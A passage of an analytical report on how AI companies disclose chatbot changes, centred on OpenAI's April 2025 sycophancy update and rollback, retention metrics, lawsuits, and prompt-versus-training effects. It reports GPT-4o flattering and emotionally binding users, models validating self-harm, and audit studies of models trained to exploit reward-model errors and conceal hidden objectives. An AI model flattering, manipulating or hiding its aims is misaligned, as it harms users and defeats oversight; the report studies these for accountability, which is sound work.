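The notes are more informative about features built to bring people back, since users can see these features and the company wants them to try them. On 28 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, would proactively text users updates that might be relevant. On 14 August it added homepage suggestions drawn from a person's past conversations. Anthropic's entry of 9 July 2026 mostly covers features for limiting use, with optional break reminders and quiet hours. The monthly recap launched alongside them, which shows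 a user's topics and most active day, might help somebody cut down or give them another reason to open the app.

### Changes that came before the note, or without one

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a note describing it as "a smart, fast model". It did not mention that the model was less friendly than GPT-4o, which was the difference many users noticed first. It also removed GPT-4o without warning. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users and, according to UNIAN, promised to give notice before removing models in future. OpenAI has mostly kept this promise in its Model Release Notes, where it gave fifteen days' notice for the final retirement of GPT-4o and ninety for o3. But the entry on the GPT-5.1 models is dated the day they were removed, and the notes contain no earlier warning.

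OpenAI promised fuller release notes in response to the sycophancy episode of April 2025. On 6 June 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini after its monitoring detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses, but had published no note at the time, so the withdrawal announcement was the first public record of the update.

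The second case concerns thinking time. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, the Extended setting as well. It disclosed this on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it than before, and the release notes contained nothing to confirm their suspicions. OpenAI's account was good, since it gave three dates and admitted the error. OpenAI could hardly have disclosed the mistake before discovering it, but it could have announced the deliberate reductions on the day it made them.

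Anthropic's list also has gaps. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but the Claude apps notes, which continue to 12 November, do not mention it. Anthropic also did not use the notes to explain Claude's tendency to tell people to go to bed.

Companies can also edit the notes after publication without marking the change. OpenAI has tidied the grammar of some old entries, which is harmless. Anthropic's edit to its 25 August 2026 entry on memory matters more. In September, the entry said that memory was on by default for individuals, free or paid, and off by default for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans. By November that sentence was gone. Anthropic may have changed the default or only shortened the entry, and its page keeps no edit history that would show which.

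## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a change made by training

In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering by changing how it trained GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. Comparing the system prompts from before and after the update would not have revealed the cause. The episode is nevertheless unusually well documented, because users objected at once, OpenAI published two explanations, and employees later told reporters how the company chose which version to release.

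### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that it had "Improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI did little else to announce it, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Users noticed right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention someone who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison cited a Reddit post in which a user had proposed selling excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the plan genius and, according to the post's title, recommended putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

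By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), every user had the earlier version by late Tuesday. OpenAI published a short explanation that day and the detailed post-mortem on Friday 2 May.

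OpenAI did not confirm which words it had changed in the prompt. Willison suspected that it had removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and decided to believe this in the absence of a denial. This is plausible, since a model that matches an excited user's mood will sound excited too. But OpenAI used the edit as a stopgap and then replaced the model, so it evidently didn't think that rewording the prompt was enough.

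### How a new reward signal can change which answer wins

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not describe the primary signal or publish any weights.

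A signal can lose influence even if nobody changes it. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid reply to the wedding poem 0.80 and a gushing one 0.50. A new thumbs signal, with half the primary signal's weight, gives them 0.50 and 0.90, since people tend to approve of praise. Another new signal, also at half weight, rewards replies that suit what the chatbot remembers about the user. This user once said they hate criticism, so the candid reply scores 0.40 and the gushing one 0.80.

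| Signals used in training | Candid reply | Gushing reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 | Candid |
| Primary and memory | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Candid |
| All three | 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.25 | 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.35 | Gushing |

The primary signal favours the candid reply by 0.30. Each new signal favours the gushing reply by 0.20, which is too little to overcome that lead alone, but together they add 0.40. The primary signal gives the same scores in every row, but its share of the total weight falls from all to half by the end.

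OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them. In this example, a team that tested either new signal alone would have seen the candid reply win and concluded that the change was safe. The memory signal is a stand-in, because OpenAI named memory among the changes but didn't describe it as a reward signal.

OpenAI's two explanations differ slightly on the thumbs data. In the first, shorter one, OpenAI presented thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Three days later, it described the thumbs signal as new in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. Both statements could be accurate if earlier models learned from the ratings less directly, but OpenAI did not explain the difference in either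 post.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. Removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore not have stopped training from favouring answers that people like. Fortune (2025) reported during the rollback that experts saw no easy fix, and that a full fix would require more substantial changes to how companies train models.

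### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a candidate model on prepared sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The company could also have blocked the launch on safety grounds, but the evaluations it used for such decisions mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of them would have flagged excessive praise for a user's wedding poem.

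The A/B tests also went well, but OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the results it examines in these tests, and it had just trained the model partly to earn better ratings. A model trained to please raters will tend to pass a test of whether raters are pleased, even if something else has gone wrong. Testing on entirely new users would have the same problem, since they may enjoy flattery as much as the earlier users did.

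That left the expert testers, whom OpenAI employs to talk to each new model. OpenAI and the press give different accounts of what the testers reported. In OpenAI's version, some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the new version off, too eager to keep the conversation going and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

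The accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion did not count as part of formal testing. But the post-mortem gives the impression of a vague unease about style, while the reporters describe a team that had identified the fault and one of its likely effects on use. The post-mortem never mentions that testers thought the model was trying to prolong conversations.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A similar test could have given the people who doubted the update a measurement to compare with the A/B results. They had only a feeling that something was wrong, and OpenAI went with the data, which Willison thought was the biggest mistake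 of the episode.

### The version employees called HH

The New York Times published its investigation in November 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

According to the reporters, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. The company tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety on users. Employees called the standout version HH. Four employees said test users preferred it and were "more likely to come back to" it daily. The reporters' own summary is that performance metrics "won out over vibes", which agrees with OpenAI's account of the launch.

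The article doesn't give how much the return rates differed, or how OpenAI would have treated a version that people liked more but returned to less often. The second would be the best evidence of how much retention counted, because if HH led on both measures, OpenAI would have made the same choice whichever one it cared about.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She also repeated its view that return visits are a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". These statements do not contradict the four employees, and the comments quoted in the article do not address how OpenAI chose HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.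 OpenAI later bought that company. Some colleagues found the tracking controversial at the time.

Later accounts overstated the importance of the return rate. The Times called it "an important measuring stick". The Decoder changed this to "the key success metrics" and later wrote that OpenAI had apparently optimised ChatGPT systematically for maximum retention. The investigation supports only the claim that the return rate was one of the measures OpenAI was watching and that the version it released did better on it.

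No account of the episode claims that OpenAI used return rates as a reward signal. As far as the public record shows, they mattered when the company compared finished models. Choosing between finished models shapes a chatbot less precisely than training on return rates would, because the company can only pick from versions it has already built. But OpenAI updates its models repeatedly, and if it prefers the version with the higher return rate each time, small differences can add up.

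The withdrawal is some evidence against the harshest reading, that OpenAI cared only about how often people came back. People in the test had returned to HH more often, yet OpenAI abandoned it within days instead of waiting for the outcry to pass. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and widespread mockery can also drive customers away, so dropping HH may have been in its commercial interest.

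### What OpenAI restored

OpenAI reverted to a late-March version of GPT-4o, which employees called GG, and described its behaviour to users as "more balanced". GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just said on X had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

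The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which the reporters describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why it mattered which version OpenAI went back to, though they do not prove that flattery caused the crises, and some of the people might have become ill anyway.

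OpenAI's public and internal reasons for retiring GPT-4o also differed. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire the model, it wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure is less informative than it seems because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. According to The Decoder's summary, the Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. The Journal also reported that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

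### What the public learned, and from whom

People who wanted to understand the update had several sources, which became available over seven months.

| Source | When | What it disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post on X | At release | That the personality had changed | How it had changed |
| OpenAI's release notes | At release | Too little, by OpenAI's own admission | The new reward signal and its effects |
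| System prompt | 27 April edit | Nothing official about the wording | The cause, which lay in training |
| First explanation | 29 April 2025 | Too much weight on short-term feedback | The failed checks |
| Post-mortem | 2 May 2025 | The thumbs signal, the failed checks and the testers' doubts | Whether test users came back more often |
| New York Times | November 2025 | The higher daily return rate and the objection about prolonged conversations | The size of the effect and its weight in the decision |

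A better release note could have mentioned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. An ordinary release note probably would not have included the return rate. OpenAI also left it out of its long post-mortem, which did list "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Only a reader who already knew to look for the return rate would recognise it in that phrase.

The return rate became public because employees talked to reporters, and some of them risked their jobs by doing so.

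### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised in the post-mortem to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not". The unannounced o4-mini update about a month later broke that promise. The late disclosure of GPT-5.2 Thinking's shorter thinking time arguably did too, although that was a change of setting and not a new model. In 2026, however, OpenAI published several notes on changes of tone, some of them minor, which it would probably not have done before the episode.

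OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update, "so users can understand the good and the bad". The October 2026 note on GPT-6 did not do this, because OpenAI put the weaker test results in a system card addendum, which few people on the free plan would open.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It seems to have had some by August 2025, when it cited internal tests to defend the warmer GPT-5. It gave no scores then or in the October 2026 note, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the tests were for those updates.

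OpenAI's most important promise was that problems of behaviour and personality could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This is hard to check because the release notes wouldn't mention a model that OpenAI decided not to release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had blocked a flattering model or never had one to block. The teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant suggest that some attention-seeking habits still reached users. OpenAI may have missed them, or may not have considered them serious enough to block a launch.

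OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for testing models, but only "in some cases", which makes the commitment hard to break. Its commitment to let people choose among several default personalities was easy to verify, and by the autumn of 2025 they could pick "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This choice gives users real control and lets the people who most enjoyed GPT-4o's warmth ask for some of it back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI hopes it will also keep people returning.

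In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in how it uses feedback. This could reduce flattery, since a user may enjoy it today and resent it in a month. The effect depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, which it has not described. The easiest measure is whether people are still using ChatGPT a month later. If OpenAI relies on that, retention would have more influence over the model's behaviour than it had in April.

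### Usage targets in the press and in court

Two numerical targets for ChatGPT's use have become public, both through newspapers. The October 2025 memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Journal attributed its report to unidentified people familiar with the matter.

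These are targets for the number of users, which a company can reach by attracting new people or by retaining existing ones. The Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them used it two days a week on average, so about 229 million people used it on a typical day. To raise that daily number by 5%, OpenAI could win another 40 million weekly users with the same habits, or persuade existing users to use ChatGPT 2.1 days a week, which is one more day every ten weeks for each person. A chatbot that ended slightly more of its replies with a reason to come back might achieve this, and few users would notice the difference.

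In the memo that set the 5% goal, Turley announced a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He also said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. By then, a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use made anyone lonely, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat more use as proof of more benefit.

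Court filings do not appear to have revealed any usage target so far. One internal document became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, it is a confidential OpenAI roadmap for the first half of 2025 that set the goal of an "intuitive AI super assistant" and counted interactions with real people among the product's competitors. The document concerns what ChatGPT should replace and gives no figure for return visits.

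Lawsuits against OpenAI have explicitly connected flattery with engagement. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) called sycophancy a "design feature" of ChatGPT. The evidence in the complaint's passages on teenagers consists of published studies, news reports, public remarks and a separate lawsuit by a family. Elsewhere, according to PPC Land, Florida quotes OpenAI's own April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive responses.

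Eight more states, including Arizona, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, which cites its protections for younger users, parental controls and break reminders. The quoted passages do not address the claim about engagement. No court has ruled on the allegations (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

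Private lawsuits include some evidence about individual users. In a complaint from January 2026, described by Dupré, the family of 40-year-old Austin Gordon states that he stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, because he was frustrated by its lack of warmth. When GPT-4o returned, he told it he felt he had "lost something". GPT-4o replied that it had "felt the break" too, and that GPT-5 did not love him as it did. Gordon later killed himself. One user's transcripts cannot show what OpenAI intended, but they suggest that his return to ChatGPT depended on the model's warmth.

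The A/B test results for HH and the other versions tested would show much more, including whether OpenAI rejected a less flattering version that people liked but returned to less often. Lawyers may eventually obtain them. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, cautions that a subpoena is a request for documents and "not a verdict".

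## What training does that no published prompt shows

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025 through post-training. Training can also produce behaviour that used to come from a prompt, or bring back a habit that an earlier model had lost. This affects how to interpret any line that enters or leaves a prompt archive.

### How a rule moves between prompt and weights

A company that finds a bad habit in a finished model can retrain the model, which is slow and may disturb other behaviour, or add a line to the system prompt, which works within minutes. The line is often a temporary fix. If the company trains the habit out of the next model, it can delete the line.

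Anthropic's rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" seems to have followed this course, at least for a while. Anthropic dropped it from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April 2026 and has since included it in some models' prompts but not others. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic explains the rule by saying that such words "come off as disingenuous". Breunig suggested watching whether the rule survives into the next generation of models.

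Willison and Breunig both attributed these changes to what training had or had not fixed, but they were guessing, because nobody outside Anthropic can see that training. If they are right, training a habit out of one model does not remove it from the next, and the prompt has to correct whatever training missed in each new model.

The same uncertainty matters more when the rule limits how hard a chatbot tries to keep people talking, because people could suspect a commercial motive, unlike with a rule about "honestly". Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot ends a reply about the wedding poem by inviting the user to continue. The figures below are invented.

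| Model | Invitations without a system prompt | Invitations with the company's prompt | What a diff of the prompts shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, rule in the prompt | 30% | 10% | – |
| New model, habit trained out | 10% | 10% | Rule deleted |
| New model, habit unchanged | 30% | 30% | Rule deleted |
| New model, habit stronger | 60% | 20% | No change |

If training has removed the habit, users notice no change when the rule is deleted from the prompt. Otherwise they get three times as many invitations, though the diff is the same in both cases. The change in the last row is the hardest to catch, because users get twice as many invitations while the published prompt stays the same.

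Anthropic sometimes explains in a system card why it added a rule to a prompt, but it does not do so in its prompt archive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model had begun suggesting a wider range of substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Research has not shown that such substitutes reduce the urge to self-harm. The Fable prompts forbid suggesting them and list "drawing red lines on skin" as an example.

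Anthropic reports that its prompt changes reduced the model's suggestions of substitutes, but that the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping was "less responsive to system prompt steering". It said it would consider dealing with this in training. Three months later it launched Fable 5.1 with a new sentence in the prompt forbidding Claude to tell people that self-harm helps them. Perhaps the training had not worked well enough, or Anthropic had found more effective wording, or it wanted both safeguards. Breunig is sure that Anthropic also trains against the behaviour, and he hopes the extra sentence will override a trained tendency to please people.

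Anthropic added a rule to the Fable 5 prompt against giving doses and timings for illegal drugs, and wrote in the card that carrying this distinction into training "remains a priority for future releases". The rule was still in the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. If it is missing from a later prompt, readers will have good reason to think training now covers it, because Anthropic announced the plan in advance. Anthropic does not appear to have announced such a plan for the deleted paragraph about encouraging continued engagement.

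A company can also steer a model while it is running, without changing its prompt or weights. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5's help with building rival AI models by altering users' requests and using steering vectors, which shift the numbers inside a model as it writes. Anthropic said users would not see these safeguards. After an angry reaction, it dropped the plan within 48 hours and instead openly switched such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic had disclosed the plan in the system card, but someone who read only the prompt would not have known about it.

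### Claude with and without its system prompt

A company can separate the effects of training from those of the system prompt by testing the same model with and without the prompt. Anthropic runs some of its wellbeing tests without the prompt to get a clearer view of the model's "underlying tendencies". It reports both sets of results side by side in the system cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

For the longer tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including what the user wants and how they will pursue it. One Claude model plays that user over several messages while the model being tested replies. Anthropic grades each conversation against a set of criteria and reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The table combines results from the Fable 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's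 margins of error.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude website, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |

Between Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June, the score on the website rose by 14 points while the score of the model alone fell by 16. In these conversations, people using the Claude app got better answers, and developers using the API without their own prompt probably got worse ones. The fall is a little under two standard errors, so chance may explain part of it, but Anthropic also describes a regression from Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 70%. Someone reading only the prompt archive would have seen Anthropic adding safety rules and might have concluded that the model was becoming safer.

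Anthropic does not give the number of conversations in these tests, but the margins allow an estimate. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the number of conversations is about

1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the score and m the margin. For Fable 5 without a prompt, this gives 3.84 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.14², or about 48. The formula can be checked against Anthropic's test on election misuse, which consists of 12 scenarios run ten times each. With 120 conversations and a score of 91%, the margin should be 5 points, and the Opus 5 card has exactly that. So the Fable 5 scores on self-harm probably rest on 40 to 50 conversations in each condition.

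That sample is large enough to show that the prompt has an effect, since the gap is 38 points for Fable 5, nearly five standard errors, and 21 points for Opus 5, a little over three. It is too small to rank the models or detect a five-point change from one release to the next.

The prompt may not account for the whole gap. Anthropic averaged Opus 5's results without the prompt across runs with thinking on and off, whereas on the website, thinking is always on. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and its switching to another model active. These mostly target subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, so they probably made little difference to conversations about self-harm. Anthropic used a "near-final" version of each prompt and updates prompts after launch, so the website scores describe the product at about the time of release.

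The prompt's effect varied by subject. In long conversations about child safety, it raised Opus 5's score from 86% to 99%, but Sonnet 4.6's fell from 92% to 85%, a drop too large to confidently attribute to chance. On election misuse, Opus 5 scored 91% with or without the prompt. The prompt also made Claude refuse more harmless requests on sensitive subjects. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.09% to 0.47%, still only about one request in 200. For the Fable 5.1 generation, Anthropic again reported that safety instructions in the prompt improved how Claude handled harmful requests.

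None of these tests measures whether Claude flatters people or encourages them to rely on it. Anthropic measures sycophancy with an automated audit, in which one AI model investigates another in about 3,200 sessions drawn from some 1,600 scenarios. A third model scores each session on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, defined as unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". The Opus 5 card charts the scores, which Anthropic warns are useful mainly for comparing models because the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. The card also reports that when a user pushes a claim Opus 5 knows to be wrong, the model gives in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but less often than other recent models.

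The audit can't separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, because the investigating model writes the system prompts for the sessions. Anthropic's closest dimension to reliance is "supporting user autonomy", meaning actions that help people act and decide for themselves. Anthropic scores warmth separately and treats a higher score as better. It has no score for trying to prolong a conversation.

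According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's reviewers found that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 was less likely than Opus 4.8 to say that Claude would always be available. Anthropic considered this an improvement, partly because it may nudge people towards other sources of help. The deleted paragraph about engagement had told Claude to avoid repeating that it was willing to keep talking, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 without that paragraph. Training may therefore have replaced the rule for this one habit. This is the best evidence so far for the training explanation, but it is weak because Anthropic gives no rates, the reviewers looked only at people in distress, and Fable 5.1 is a different model.

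### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Testing a model with and without a prompt shows what it tends to do, but finding out why is harder. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked teams of researchers to find it.

In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to please the reward model, an AI that imitates human ratings and supplies the scores used in post-training. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. It trained Haiku on AI-written documents claiming that reward models really make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which it had never practised. It had apparently learned a general habit of doing whatever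 it believed would score well. At first it admitted this freely, so Anthropic also trained it not to reveal its reasons.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After the teams had done some open-ended work, Anthropic gave each one an example of the model's odd behaviours and asked what had caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. When a researcher asked why a sushi recipe contained chocolate, the model replied vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour. Asked to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. The teams also wrote the opening words of the model's answers, which sometimes led it to make remarks about not mentioning reward models.

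Three of the four teams found the cause after locating the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, using sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding concepts in a model's internal activity. Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour would have located the documents equally well. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not find the cause.

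Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that in real life a neat set of documents may not explain a problem. But someone with only a published prompt is in a much weaker position than the team that failed. That team knew something was wrong with the model, had an example of the bad behaviour, and could question the model for as long as it liked. The model's secret aim came entirely from training, so even its full prompt would not have revealed it.

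The errors in the experiment were invented, but real ratings can have similar flaws, as the thumbs-up signal behind ChatGPT's April 2025 update did.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Two months later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released a larger successor, *AuditBench* (2026), made up of 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, emotional bonding with the user or secret loyalty to a country. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained each model to show its behaviour and to deny it. The system prompt called the model "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research" and did not mention the behaviour, so someone who read only the prompt would not have known about it.

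This time the investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 16 attempts at each model. It could write messages, hold long conversations and set system prompts. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. With chat abilities alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot, which ordinary apps don't allow.

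The agent did far better with models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it than with models that had learned it from sample conversations. For the second group, the best tool helped only modestly, and hardly at all when the researchers had trained the models harder against disclosing the behaviour. Consumer chatbots learn much of their manner from sample and rated conversations, so the second group probably resembles them more closely.

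The benchmark also has an encouraging result for anyone worried about chatbots being trained to keep users coming back. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting with the models, because these habits appeared in ordinary replies. A habit can bring people back only if they encounter it, so habits of this kind are much easier to notice than a secret loyalty that appears only when someone asks about a particular country.

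Sheshadri and colleagues made their models' behaviours strong enough to stand out from the original Llama, but smaller changes are harder to notice. If a company's next model invited people to continue in 13% of replies, up from 10%, a person or agent chatting with it would see nothing unusual. Detecting the change would take a large scripted test of both models, like the one described earlier for the deleted paragraph on engagement.

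### What behaviour specifications add

Outsiders can judge a model's behaviour against a behaviour specification, whichever layer the behaviour comes from. Anthropic states in its system cards that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, the company's main specification. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which includes the commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in dated versions and sometimes announces revisions in its Model Release Notes.

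*SpecEval* (2025) reports outside researchers' tests of whether 16 models follow these documents. The tests used 2,360 prompts derived automatically from the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with language models as judges. Anthropic's models followed their specification most closely, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still averaged 84% on the company's own constitution. Some of the shortfall may come from the judges.

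In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 rules from the Model Spec, the constitution and nine other documents, such as financial regulations. They kept the rules that an AI could follow or break in a single reply and wrote four tests for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. According to their abstract, GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that apply to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs.

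The GPT-4o figure should be treated with caution. A Claude model scored the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies score the same answers, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's overall score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, so a later Model Spec would include rules that OpenAI wrote after training it.

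Another of Rhodes and Singer's results is easier to trust because it relies on comparisons. After adjusting for each specification's difficulty, they could not show that models follow their own developer's specification better than other companies' models do. Perhaps the specifications mostly describe good behaviour that every developer trains for. If so, a high score would not prove that a company had trained its model on its specification.

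Neither test can check the commitment about time on site. Rhodes and Singer excluded rules that a firm has to carry out, because no single reply can keep or break them. A promise about what OpenAI optimises for is such a rule, since it concerns how the company chooses reward signals and finished models. A chatbot could pass every test of its replies while OpenAI broke the promise. A single reply also can't show whether someone is becoming too reliant on a chatbot, since that happens over weeks.

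### What the companies keep private

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published some information about post-training. Anthropic had AI models read summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and reported the bad habits they found, such as stating a guess as a confident answer. The table lists the four kinds of information that would help most with a question about retention, and the closest thing any of the three companies has published to each.

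| Information | Closest disclosure | Still private |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | OpenAI named its thumbs signal after the April 2025 update; xAI described lowering rewards for undesirable behaviour | How much each signal counts |
| Preference data | Anthropic mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection" | What the workers compare, what they tend to prefer, and whether users' ratings count too |
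| A/B test results | OpenAI reported that test users liked the April 2025 update | Return rates, time spent and the versions it rejected |
| Launch criteria | OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch; Anthropic publishes thresholds for catastrophic risks | The level of sycophancy or reliance that would stop a release |

Commercial secrecy probably explains much of this. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of one part with internal discussions and flag any important omissions. The company told the model that it generally wanted to be as transparent as possible but did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information". That would almost certainly include reward weights and the results of user tests. Mythos 5 identified two main shortfalls, neither of them about rewards or user data, and Anthropic revised the draft.

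A company could publish its launch criteria, such as the highest sycophancy rate it would accept, without revealing how it trains a model to stay within that limit. At present, outsiders can only infer these criteria from what a company releases. For instance, xAI released Grok 4.1 with a sycophancy rate of up to 23%, so any limit it had was at least that high.

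## Arguments over publishing, and what users and governments ask for

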